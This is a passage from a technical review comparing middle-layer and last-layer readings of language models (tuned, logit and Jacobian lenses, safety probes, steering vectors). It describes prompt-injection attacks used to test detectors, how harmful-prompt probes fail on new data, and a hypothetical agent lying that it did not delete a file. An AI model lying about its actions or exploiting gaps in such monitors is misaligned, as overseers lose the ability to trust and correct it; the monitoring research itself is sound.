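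These results support a change of format, but Yom Din and colleagues fitted maps only from lower layers to higher ones, and the tuned lens works in that direction too. We can learn little about what the last layer has lost from how well a middle layer predicts it. Suppose a middle vector is (a, b) and the last one is (a, 0). A linear map predicts the last vector perfectly from the middle one, although b has disappeared. If the last vector is instead (a, b, c), where c comes from other tokens, the map can't predict c, although the last layer has kept everything from the middle one.

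### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

A translator could use statistical clues that the model itself does not use. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most influenced the tuned lens's output. They erased a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average value, then measured how much the output changed. After finding the most influential direction, they looked for the next one at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased the same directions in the model and ran the remaining blocks.

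In Pythia 410M, at layer 18 of 24, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Directions that barely influenced the lens still had a slight influence on the model, as we would expect if later blocks use information that does not feed directly into the current prediction.

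Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced their values with those from a different text. The resulting changes in the lens's probabilities resembled the changes in the model's. The resemblance was stronger at later layers, and stronger for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These tests make it unlikely that the tuned lens merely finds coincidental clues, though both reported results come from small models.

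### Detecting prompt injections

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. They ran Pythia 12B on nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the log-probability that the lens gave each possible answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only and tested whether the detectors flagged the attacks.

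For comparison, they measured how unusual the middle layer's vector was, using a distance that accounts for the covariance of vectors from normal prompts. The table gives AUROCs, using the better of the two outlier detectors for each lens. The last column gives the model's accuracy on normal prompts and under attack.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer vector | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
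|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
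| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |

The averages are 0.88 for the tuned lens, 0.81 for the logit lens and 0.89 for the middle-layer vector. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens, but reading every layer through it was no better overall than reading one middle layer directly. Choosing the better of two detectors also slightly inflates the averages for both lenses.

The tuned lens mostly detected attacks best where they succeeded, which makes sense for a method that tracks the model's answer probabilities. On MC TACO, however, the attack nearly always worked, yet it could be detected perfectly from the middle-layer vector and not from the answer probabilities. The lens detector keeps only a few numbers per layer, so it discards most of what the vector contains. The test also used a single attack sentence, so an unusual vector may reflect the odd wording rather than the attack's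 effect on the model. AUROC does not measure how many attacks either method would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Information that the output does not need

The tuned lens's training target limits what it can show. Suppose a middle-layer vector contains both the next word and the fact that the speaker is lying. If that fact does not affect the next word, a translator can drop it without increasing its loss. So the tuned lens shows that later layers can receive information relevant to the output in a new format, but it cannot show what happens to the rest of the information. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which applies the same training recipe to newer models, interprets the results only as measures of how accessible the predictions are. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that the tuned lens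 is better at revealing what a model will predict than what it is computing.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared the two older lenses with a new one, the Jacobian lens, which replaces the learned translator with a measured cause and effect. It computes how a small change to a vector at layer l would change the final vectors at the same and later tokens, and averages this over 1,000 prompts:

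J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t) over tokens t, tokens t′ ≥ t, and prompts

The lens then applies the normalisation and unembedding to J_l h_l. The top tokens are those that, on average, the vector would make the model more likely to produce now or later. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the next-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the final block sometimes added noise. They suspect that this block mainly calibrates the next-token probabilities and holds less information about meaning.

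One of their prompts asked for the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. To answer "red", the model first has to work out "Mars", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Depth is a percentage of the model's layers.

| Lens | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Meaningless fragments below 58% depth, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from 38% depth onwards |

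The tuned lens had learned to predict the answer from early clues, which hid the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, but they found the same pattern on six larger sets of prompts with a known intermediate step. The tuned lens recovered the fewest of these steps, even though it matched the model's final output best at every depth.

In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens's top token was "orange" over a range of layers and "edly", the rest of the word, in the last few. The middle layers thus contained information that the current output did not need, as the argument for reading them assumes.

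The last layers may still have encoded "orange" after the switch to "edly". Close to the end, J_l approaches the identity, so the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens and lists only what the unembedding would produce. A trace of "orange" in a direction that hardly affects the logits would not show up. Such directions may hold a lot of information, since even in the middle layers, the combinations of directions that the Jacobian lens picks out account for at most 10% of the vectors' variance.

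Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is almost the identity. Its advantage over the logit lens there comes from the constant b_l, which is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that common tokens dominate the predictions of early layers. This pattern may partly come from the lens, because adding the same constant to every vector tends to favour common tokens.

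The Jacobian lens does not work on every model without changes. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the lens did much worse than the plain logit lens on that model. In the early layers, the typical rank of the target token was about 8,320. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each text when computing J_l improved this to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408, still roughly 100 times worse than the logit lens. The improvement suggests that massive activations at the first token distort the average. GPT-2 is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the failure doesn't refute the results on Claude. A follow-up, *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, adapts the lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash by holding fixed the way the model mixes its parallel residual streams.

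### How to test for loss

A lens could instead use the truth as its target. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this with artificial sequences, whose correct next-token probabilities are known, but warns that such a lens may find structure the model does not use. Safety probes can too, because they learn from labels rather than from the model's output. This is mostly an advantage for a monitor, which only needs to detect deception, whether or not the model uses the same signal.

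To test directly whether the last layer has lost something, one could take a probe w that works at a middle layer m and try to predict its score from the last layer at the same token:

w · h_m ≈ u · h_L + c

Here u and c are the weights and constant, fitted after standardising h_L. If the prediction is accurate on new texts, a linear probe can still read the information from h_L. If the linear prediction fails but a small neural network succeeds, the later blocks have re-encoded the information. If both fail even with plenty of data, the information is lost for practical purposes, although Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that some function could still recover it.

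The layer comparisons described earlier are rough evidence that the last layers keep information but make it somewhat harder for a linear probe to read. In the residual stream, Odonnat and colleagues' probes were on average only slightly less accurate at the last layer than at 60% depth, and Boxo and colleagues' deception probes also did only slightly worse towards the end. If the last layers had erased the information, accuracy would have fallen to near chance. The gap was larger for sentiment than for other tasks, so the difficulty depends on the property being probed, and a result for one kind of deception may not hold for another.

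## The case for reading the last layers

One argument for monitoring the last layers is that the next token depends only on the final vector. By the time that vector is computed, every block has contributed, including all the attention layers that bring in information from earlier tokens. The final vector contains what the model is about to write, while a middle-layer vector may still contain options that later blocks discard. On this view, the end of the network is the natural place to detect a coming refusal or the first word of a harmful answer.

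Many safety probes read the last layers, often with little argument for that choice. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, note that earlier work on detecting malicious prompts mainly used the last token's vector at the last layer, and they do the same. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) puts its probe at 95% depth, which is layer 30 of a 32-layer model, on the grounds that medium-to-high layers capture meaning well. That reason would equally justify layer 20.

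### What a last-layer probe can read

Let n = Norm(h_L) be the final vector after normalisation, and let z = W_U n be the list of logits. The unembedding W_U has far more rows than columns (about 128,000 against 7,168 in V4-Pro). Normally it also has full column rank, meaning that only n = 0 makes every logit zero. The logits then determine the vector:

n = (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ W_Uᵀ z

Any linear probe on n is therefore a weighted sum of the logits:

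w · n + b = u · z + b, where u = W_U (W_Uᵀ W_U)⁻¹ w

Probabilities contain slightly less than logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. Taking the ratio of two probabilities cancels the constant:

log(p_t / p_s) = (W_t − W_s) · n

Here W_t and W_s are the unembedding rows of tokens t and s. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses such ratios to recover the final vector, up to a linear map, from about as many probabilities as the vector has coordinates.

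Suppose the rows for "cup", "mug" and "sink" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and n is (2, 1). The logits are 2, 1 and −3, and the probabilities are 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. The log ratios of "cup" and "mug" to "sink" are 5 and 4. This gives the equations 2n₁ + n₂ = 5 and n₁ + 2n₂ = 4, whose only solution is n = (2, 1).

The recovery fails for a direction that raises every logit equally. The largest coordinate in GPT-2's last layer nearly does this, but a probe can still read such a coordinate.

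Measurements suggest that the rank condition roughly holds. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) collected the logits of Pythia 1.4B for many random prompts and found that they varied along almost exactly 2,048 directions, the width of the model's vectors. For a model of width 768, it found 757 directions, so about 11 either barely varied or barely affected the logits.

A probe that reads h_L before the final normalisation can also read the vector's length and, if the model uses LayerNorm, the mean of its coordinates, but neither affects the model's output. Apart from these numbers and any direction that shifts all logits equally, a last-layer probe depends only on the next-token distribution. If two situations produce exactly the same distribution, no probe on the normalised vector can distinguish them, however much training data it has.

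### Reading the distribution instead of the text

A text monitor has access only to the tokens that the model outputs. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a 20% probability of being the first word of its reply to a harmful request and a 0.01% probability for a harmless one, and happens to begin with "Sure" both times. The text monitor gets the same first word in both cases, but a last-layer probe can use the difference in probability.

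The probabilities of the tokens a model doesn't pick can contain a surprising amount of information. Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a hidden prompt from next-token distributions. On prompts similar to its training data, the network recovered 24.3% word for word from a single Llama 2 Chat distribution and 51.1% from 64 successive distributions. A method that used only the model's written output recovered 21.1%. On a different set of prompts, drawn from conversations about helpfulness and harm, the network recovered only 1.5% from a single distribution, though exact recovery is a much harder task than most monitors face.

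Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection for Free*, built a monitor on this idea. It takes the distribution for the first token of Llama 2's reply, computes the log-odds of every token in the vocabulary, and applies a logistic regression that gives most tokens zero weight. For unlikely tokens, log-odds are nearly linear in the logits, so the monitor is close to a linear probe on the last layer. The table shows the share of toxic prompts the monitor caught in two collections of real user prompts.

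| Detector | ToxicChat, 1% false positives | ToxicChat, 0.1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 1% | LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All first-token logits | 81.2% | 42.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% |
| Logit of "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% | 43.7% | 2.0% |
| LlamaGuard (a separate model) | 49.7% | 5.3% | 67.5% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 39.0% | 6.1% | 81.6% | 63.7% |

This is good evidence that a last-layer monitor can work at strict thresholds, which most probe studies do not test. But the detector was trained on prompts from the same collections, while LlamaGuard ran with its default instructions. ToxicChat's test set has 4,721 harmless prompts, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only about five false alarms, and the figures in that column are rough. Hu and colleagues argue that the method works because safety training raises the probability of refusing a toxic prompt, even when the model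 ends up complying. The method may therefore do worse on a model without such training, or on harms that the model never learned to refuse.

In a smaller test with 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, Hu and colleagues also tried to detect toxic prompts from text alone, by sampling 100 replies to each prompt and counting the refusals. At a false-positive rate of 1%, counting refusals caught none of the toxic prompts, while the logit of "I" as the first word of the reply caught 31%. The model apparently refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, so no threshold on the count could separate them from the toxic ones.

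Some text monitors are themselves language models with a classifier at the end. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) removes the unembedding from a small Qwen3.5 model and applies a linear classifier to the final vector at each token of the reply. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), also processes a chatbot's tokens one at a time, labeling each as safe, unsafe or controversial. Both receive only the text of the model they monitor. HaloGuard's final vector no longer has to predict a token, so its success with its own last layer is weak evidence that a chatbot's last layer would be good to monitor.

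### Self-harm posts

The clearest layer comparison favouring the last layers comes from Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They trained probes to separate social media posts about self-harm from other posts, using 400 posts from the X-Sensitive dataset and 600 from SH-Detection. The probes were penalised logistic regressions on the vector of each post's last token. At the last layer, this vector was the block's output before the final normalisation.

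| Model | Layers | Best layer and AUROC, X-Sensitive | Best layer and AUROC, SH-Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28 | 28 (0.703) | 27 (0.923) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 16 (0.808) | 16 (0.952) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 28 (0.804) | 27 (0.972) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 34 (0.817) | 34 (0.969) |

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros place the best layers at 93% to 97% depth, apparently counting layers from zero. By the table's numbering, the last layer was best in six of eight cases and the second-to-last was best in the other two.

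This result is unlikely to occur eight times by chance, but the method may have favoured late layers. The probes used raw vectors and the same penalty at every depth, and a fixed penalty is weaker where vectors are longer. Scale varied widely between models, with the raw gap between the two groups' average scores ranging from 3.1 to 6,767.

In at least one case, a simpler probe worked about as well at a middle layer as at a late one. For Llama 3.2 3B on SH-Detection, the difference-of-means direction separated the groups best at layer 14, where their average scores were 2.20 standard deviations apart, compared with 2.08 at layer 27. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93. The trained probe, which can combine weak signals from many directions, kept improving until layer 27.

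The direction also changed with depth. The average cosine similarity was 0.76 to 0.92 between directions from neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between directions from the first and last thirds of a model. A team that moves a monitor from the middle of a model to the end therefore has to retrain it.

The study covers only models with up to 4 billion parameters, and its probes classify text a person wrote rather than text the model is about to write. The last layers may have done well because a despairing post is likely to continue differently from a post about a football match.

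### Last-layer probes on new kinds of prompts

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes for malicious prompts still work on data unlike their training examples. They used seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources.

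On HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections that contain only harmful requests, the same probes caught between 0% and 43%. A different threshold would not always have helped. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in another set, Dolly, but none of the HarmBench prompts, so any threshold that kept false positives on Dolly to 10% or less would also have caught nothing from HarmBench.

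To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

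The probes had evidently learned the style of the malicious datasets. Even a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original task. The training data had no harmless prompts written in the style of the malicious ones, so the probes could separate the two largely by style. They therefore failed because of the training data as much as the layer.

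The comparison of layers supports this. Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval at three depths and tested them on AdvBench.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

The middle layer averages 38.7% and the last layer 39.8%. On this evidence, neither location generalises better, and moving the probe to the middle would not have fixed the problem.

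When Wang and colleagues instead asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models identified 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones. Such a question forces the last layer to represent harmfulness, because the next token has to express it. A team could therefore append such a question before reading the last layer, though this takes some extra computation.

### When earlier layers give a better answer

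One objection to reading the last layers is that the final output can hide what earlier layers computed. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a classification task with up to 40 worked examples, either all correctly labelled or all incorrectly labelled. The wrong labels were consistent, so every vegetable might be labelled "sport". They then used the logit lens to see which label scored highest at each layer for a new item.

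In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. The two accuracies diverged near the middle of the network (between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J), and with wrong examples accuracy fell from there to the end. The table compares full models with versions that skip the late layers, with results averaged over 14 datasets.

| Model and layers kept | Wrong examples, full model | Wrong examples, late layers skipped | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers skipped |
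|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J, 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX, 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain is clear in this table. But Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern in all 11 models they tested. In Llama-2-7B, for example, layer 19 did better than the full model on all 14 datasets.

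The errors came mostly from late attention heads that copy labels from similar examples. In GPT-J, removing only the late attention heads restored accuracy to 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0%. Removing five heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens works badly. On a task with three possible labels, when the examples were wrong, accuracy peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

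These results show that the model's answer can get worse with depth, but not that the last layer has lost the information about which label is correct. The logit lens picks the label with the higher logit, whereas a trained probe can use every logit. Halawi and colleagues point out that high accuracy with the logit lens implies that a probe would succeed, but not the reverse. They did not train probes on the last layer, so we don't know whether one would have recovered the correct label.

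*Inside-Out* (2025) has a similar limitation. In all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of facts, a probe on internal vectors identified correct answers better than any score based on the model's output. The probe's average advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. However, the output scores were fixed measures, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer being true. A classifier trained on the full output distribution might have reduced the probe's advantage.

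Models also don't always reach the right answer first and override it later. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) studied sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion, and used the logit lens to track how strongly three models leaned towards the correct answer. The lean peaked at 73% depth in Gemma-2-2B and at 94% in Mistral-7B before weakening, but in Llama-3.1-70B it grew until the last layer. The models come from different families, so the difference may not be due to size.

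In the 32-layer model studied in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the user's opinion began to influence the answer around layer 12, before the model started retrieving an answer at layer 17. Later layers therefore had no finished correct answer to override.

### What follows for detecting lies

When a model lies, what it writes doesn't match what it represents as true. Supporters of reading the last layers can reasonably say that these layers show what the model will write, since the final vector determines the next word. They can also hope that the truth leaves a trace in the next-word distribution, as a suppressed refusal did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Halawi and colleagues instead consider intermediate computations a promising place to look for harmful behaviour, because harmful and normal behaviour often diverge there.

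The last layers may not distinguish a lie from an honest mistake. Suppose two AI agents have each deleted a file, and a user asks whether they did. Both answer "No", but only one has a record of the deletion, so only that one is lying. If their next-token distributions match, so do their normalised last vectors, and only an earlier layer can reveal the difference. Real distributions would rarely match exactly, and a probe might pick up small differences in the logits of unlikely tokens. But training doesn't generally reward keeping those differences, and they might vary from one lie to the next.

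A last-layer probe is also most likely to work at the position where the model is choosing between "Yes" and "No". One token later, the final vector only has to predict what comes after "No", which may be a comma in both cases. The middle layers may still hold information about the deleted file at that later token, because the rest of the reply could depend on it.

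## At which layer steering changes behaviour

The middle-layer and last-layer views conflict most over steering. A probe can work if a layer contains the information, but a steering vector works only if the rest of the model also acts on it. Early studies of traits such as sycophancy found the largest effects in the first half of the model. A 2026 study of single-word facts found that steering in the middle had no effect, while steering near the end worked. These findings conflict much less once we account for which tokens the vector is added to and whether the desired word is the same in every context.

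### What happens to an added vector

Suppose we add a vector for "disagree with the user" after layer 13 of a 32-layer model. The remaining 19 layers process it together with the rest of the text, so the same vector can lead to "No" after one question and "Actually" after another. Attention in those layers can also carry the change to later tokens.

A vector added after the final block gets no such processing. In a model with RMSNorm, adding αv to h_L changes the logit z_t of token t to

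z′_t = (r / r′) · z_t + (α / r′) · W_t · (g ⊙ v)

where r and r′ are the RMS of the vector before and after the addition, g is the list of gains in the final normalisation, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The first term stretches or shrinks all the old logits by the same factor. The second favours the same tokens in every context, and only its overall size varies. The addition therefore acts almost as a fixed change to the logits.

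In the earlier example about tea, the logits of "cup", "mug" and "sink" are 2, 1 and 0. Adding a fixed 3 to the logit of "sink" raises its probability from 9% to 67%. The same addition multiplies the odds of "sink" against any other word by 20, even in a text about tennis. A fixed change like this is useful for producing one particular word, but it can't make a model disagree with its user, because the words that express disagreement depend on the question.

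Late steering can still affect the rest of a text by changing which tokens the model chooses. A model that has just written "Paris" will probably go on to write about Paris. But the added vector itself is not available to later tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that later tokens depend little on an earlier token's top layers, so in practice this limit applies well before the final block.

### A fixed length counts for less in later layers

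Each block normalises its input, so the effect of a steering vector depends on how far it turns the residual-stream vector. In GPT2-XL, residual-stream vectors grow by about 4.5% per layer, so the same steering vector turns them much less at later layers. The table assumes a residual-stream vector of length 100 at layer 6 and a steering vector of length 50 at right angles to the residual stream.

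| Layer | Length of the residual-stream vector | Relative length of the steering vector | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 50% | 27° |
| 24 | 221 | 23% | 13° |
| 41 | 467 | 11% | 6° |

The steering vector would need a length of 233 to turn the layer-41 vector by 27°. Computing a new steering vector at each layer partly removes this disadvantage, because the difference between two averages tends to grow as the vectors do. But it may not grow at the same rate, so a fair comparison requires tuning the strength separately for each layer.

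### Evidence for the early and middle layers

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) popularised the method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's vectors from the other's at one layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the vectors at the start of a new prompt. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

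In this test, the vector already worked at the first layer. Its effect peaked at layer 6 of 48 and then declined, although Turner and colleagues write that the middle layers work best. For their other examples they usually searched only layers 6 to 24, so they rarely tested the second half of the model. The design also favoured early layers, because a vector added to the first few tokens can influence the continuation only if later tokens attend to those tokens.

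Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues made the standard layer comparison in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023; often cited in its conference version as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). They studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and willingness to accept correction, in two sizes of Llama 2 Chat. For each behaviour, they collected questions with two options, A and B, and ended each question once with the letter that matches the behaviour and once with the other letter. The steering vector at a layer is the average difference between the residual-stream vectors at these two letters.

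They then added or subtracted this vector at every token after the question and measured how the probability of the answer letter matching the behaviour changed on 50 new questions. The effect was largest around layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding the vector at layer 13 of the larger model raised the average probability of answers that show a survival instinct from 35% to 63%, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 28%. Steering had little effect on sycophancy, where the average probability went from 63% to 60% with the vector added and to 56% with it subtracted.

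Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at all layers and acknowledged that this could skew the choice of layer. They used the letter test to choose the layer, then showed that steering also changes free-form answers. Their results therefore show that a middle layer works for free-form text, but not that it works best.

Panickssery and colleagues also took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It worked at earlier layers too, sometimes better than at layer 13. A good steering vector can evidently work even in early layers, where one can't extract it because the vectors for matching and non-matching answers don't separate until about a third of the way up. The effect fell steeply at around layer 17. The growth of the model's own vectors from layer to layer is unlikely to be the main cause, because at GPT2-XL's growth rate, four layers would reduce the steering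 vector's relative length by only 16%. The researchers suggest that by then the model has already used the information for further processing.

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) tested that idea more directly in LLaVA-Next 7B, a language model that also takes images. The model converts an image into tokens that come before the text. The researchers computed vectors for 50 random pairs of image classes, added them to all the image tokens at one layer, and asked the model about the picture. A vector for pizza made the model describe a photo of hay bales on a farm as a picnic. Steering had less effect at deeper layers.

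They then set all the image tokens' vectors to zero at different layers. This ruined the model's answers in the early layers but hardly affected their coherence after layer 12. Unlike a comparison of steering vectors, this test does not depend on the vectors' length. It suggests that the text tokens already contain the necessary image information by layer 12, so changing the image tokens after that makes little difference. However, coherence is an imperfect measure, because a coherent answer can still describe the image wrongly.

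Linear probes could identify the image class well from the image tokens throughout the model, even in layers where changing those tokens made little difference. Rajaram and colleagues also steered with the difference between the unembedding rows of two class names. On image tokens, this worked no better than a random vector. The model produces no words at those positions, so a direction taken from the unembedding has no special use there.

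### Single-word facts

The main evidence for steering at late layers comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026). Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. The prompts have one-token answers and fall into five families. For each family, Billa chose one answer as the target, subtracted the average vector of the other prompts from the average vector of prompts with that answer, and added the difference to the other prompts' vectors. The table shows how much this raised the target's probability when done at the middle layer and at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate.

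| Family and example | Target | Prompts with that answer | Gain at layer 13 | Gain at the logit lens's best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences: "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | "November" | 10 of 433 | 0.000 | 0.157 (layer 24) |
| Word forms: "The opposite of hot is" | "thin" | 4 of 506 | 0.000 | 0.386 (layer 24) |
| Analogies: "hot is to cold as big is to" | "dark" | 3 of 348 | 0.000 | 0.191 (layer 24) |
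| Arithmetic: "2 + 5 =" | "9" | 74 of 620 | 0.006 | 0.239 (layer 23) |
| Geography: "Paris is the capital of" | "Spanish" | 56 of 564 | 0.000 | 0.003 (layer 25) |

When Billa tried every layer, the best one was always between 22 and 24, including for geography, where layer 22 worked. The exact sizes of the gains are unreliable because the vectors for "thin" and "dark" are based on only four and three prompts, and the gains vary between tests. For sequences at layer 24, the gain was 0.157 in one test and 0.350 in another. But arithmetic, with 74 target prompts, shows the same contrast between the middle and late layers.

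A second demonstration used prompts about London and a vector for "Paris". Steering with the vector at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B left the text unchanged, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In the 16-layer OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, steering failed at layer 8 and worked at layer 13.

### Predicting the best layer with the logit lens

Billa found that steering tended to have a larger effect at layers with higher logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two across layers was 0.63 to 0.92, depending on the family and model. In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24.

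Both quantities rise with depth, which explains part of the correlation. With depth held constant, the correlation over all five families in Gemma-2-2B was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant. When the final layer was excluded, using the lens to choose a layer achieved at least 99.6% of the best possible gain in every family. Always choosing layer 24 did almost as well, achieving 100% or close to it in three families, 92% in arithmetic and 79% in geography.

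Near the output, adding a steering vector d to the hidden state h roughly adds the logits of d to those of h, so d helps if the unembedding maps it to a higher logit for the target. Billa calls a concept output-aligned when the model's own unembedding can decode it in this way. The tuned lens was a worse guide to the best layer, which it identified only for geography. The model does not apply the lens's learned correction when it processes a steering vector.

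Logit-lens accuracy also helped predict which concepts steering can change at all. Billa built 25 pairs of contrasting answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "ancient" and "modern". In five models, a pair's highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering gain. In Gemma-2-2B, the accuracy for "Europe" and "Asia" was 41% and the gain was 0.198, while both were zero for "ancient" and "modern". Many pairs scored zero on both measures, which inflates the correlation. Among pairs with accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

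Fairly high accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work. For "even" and "odd", accuracy was 27%, but steering had almost no effect because the difference between the two averages did not point towards the word "odd".

### Probe accuracy is a poor guide to steering

Billa also trained logistic regression probes, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer. Steering at the probe's best layer for sequences raised the probability of "November" by only 0.004. Billa concludes that we can learn little about steering from a linear separation between two groups, because a probe with 2,304 inputs can separate almost any two.

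That explains high accuracy on the training examples, but Billa tested the probes on held-out ones. Class imbalance is a more likely reason. If the probes separated prompts with the target answer from the rest, as the description suggests, then always guessing "not the target" would score 97.7% for sequences, 99% for word forms and analogies, 88% for arithmetic and 90% for geography. For arithmetic and geography, the wording of the prompts could explain the remaining accuracy. For example, a prompt that ends in "people speak" is more likely to have the answer "Spanish" than one that ends in "is the capital of".

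A similar problem affects the nonlinear probes that Billa uses to argue that the middle layers already contain the answers in a form the unembedding can't read. On geography, such a probe reached 100% accuracy although the model answered only 60.1% of the prompts correctly, so the probe must have learned some answers from its training labels. The model may therefore not have worked out the answer by layer 13, in which case attention heads in later blocks would fetch it from earlier tokens and override the steering. Rajaram and colleagues' result is better evidence that probes can succeed where steering fails, because their probes had to distinguish 1,000 image classes.

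### The drop at the final layer

In several of the models Billa tested, logit-lens accuracy falls at the final layer, sometimes almost to zero. The lens at that layer is the same as the model's own output step, so the two should be equally accurate. Yet in Gemma-2-2B, the model answers 60.1% of the geography prompts correctly, while the lens at layer 25, the final layer, gets only 28.0% right. For arithmetic, the figures are 65.7% and 57.3%.

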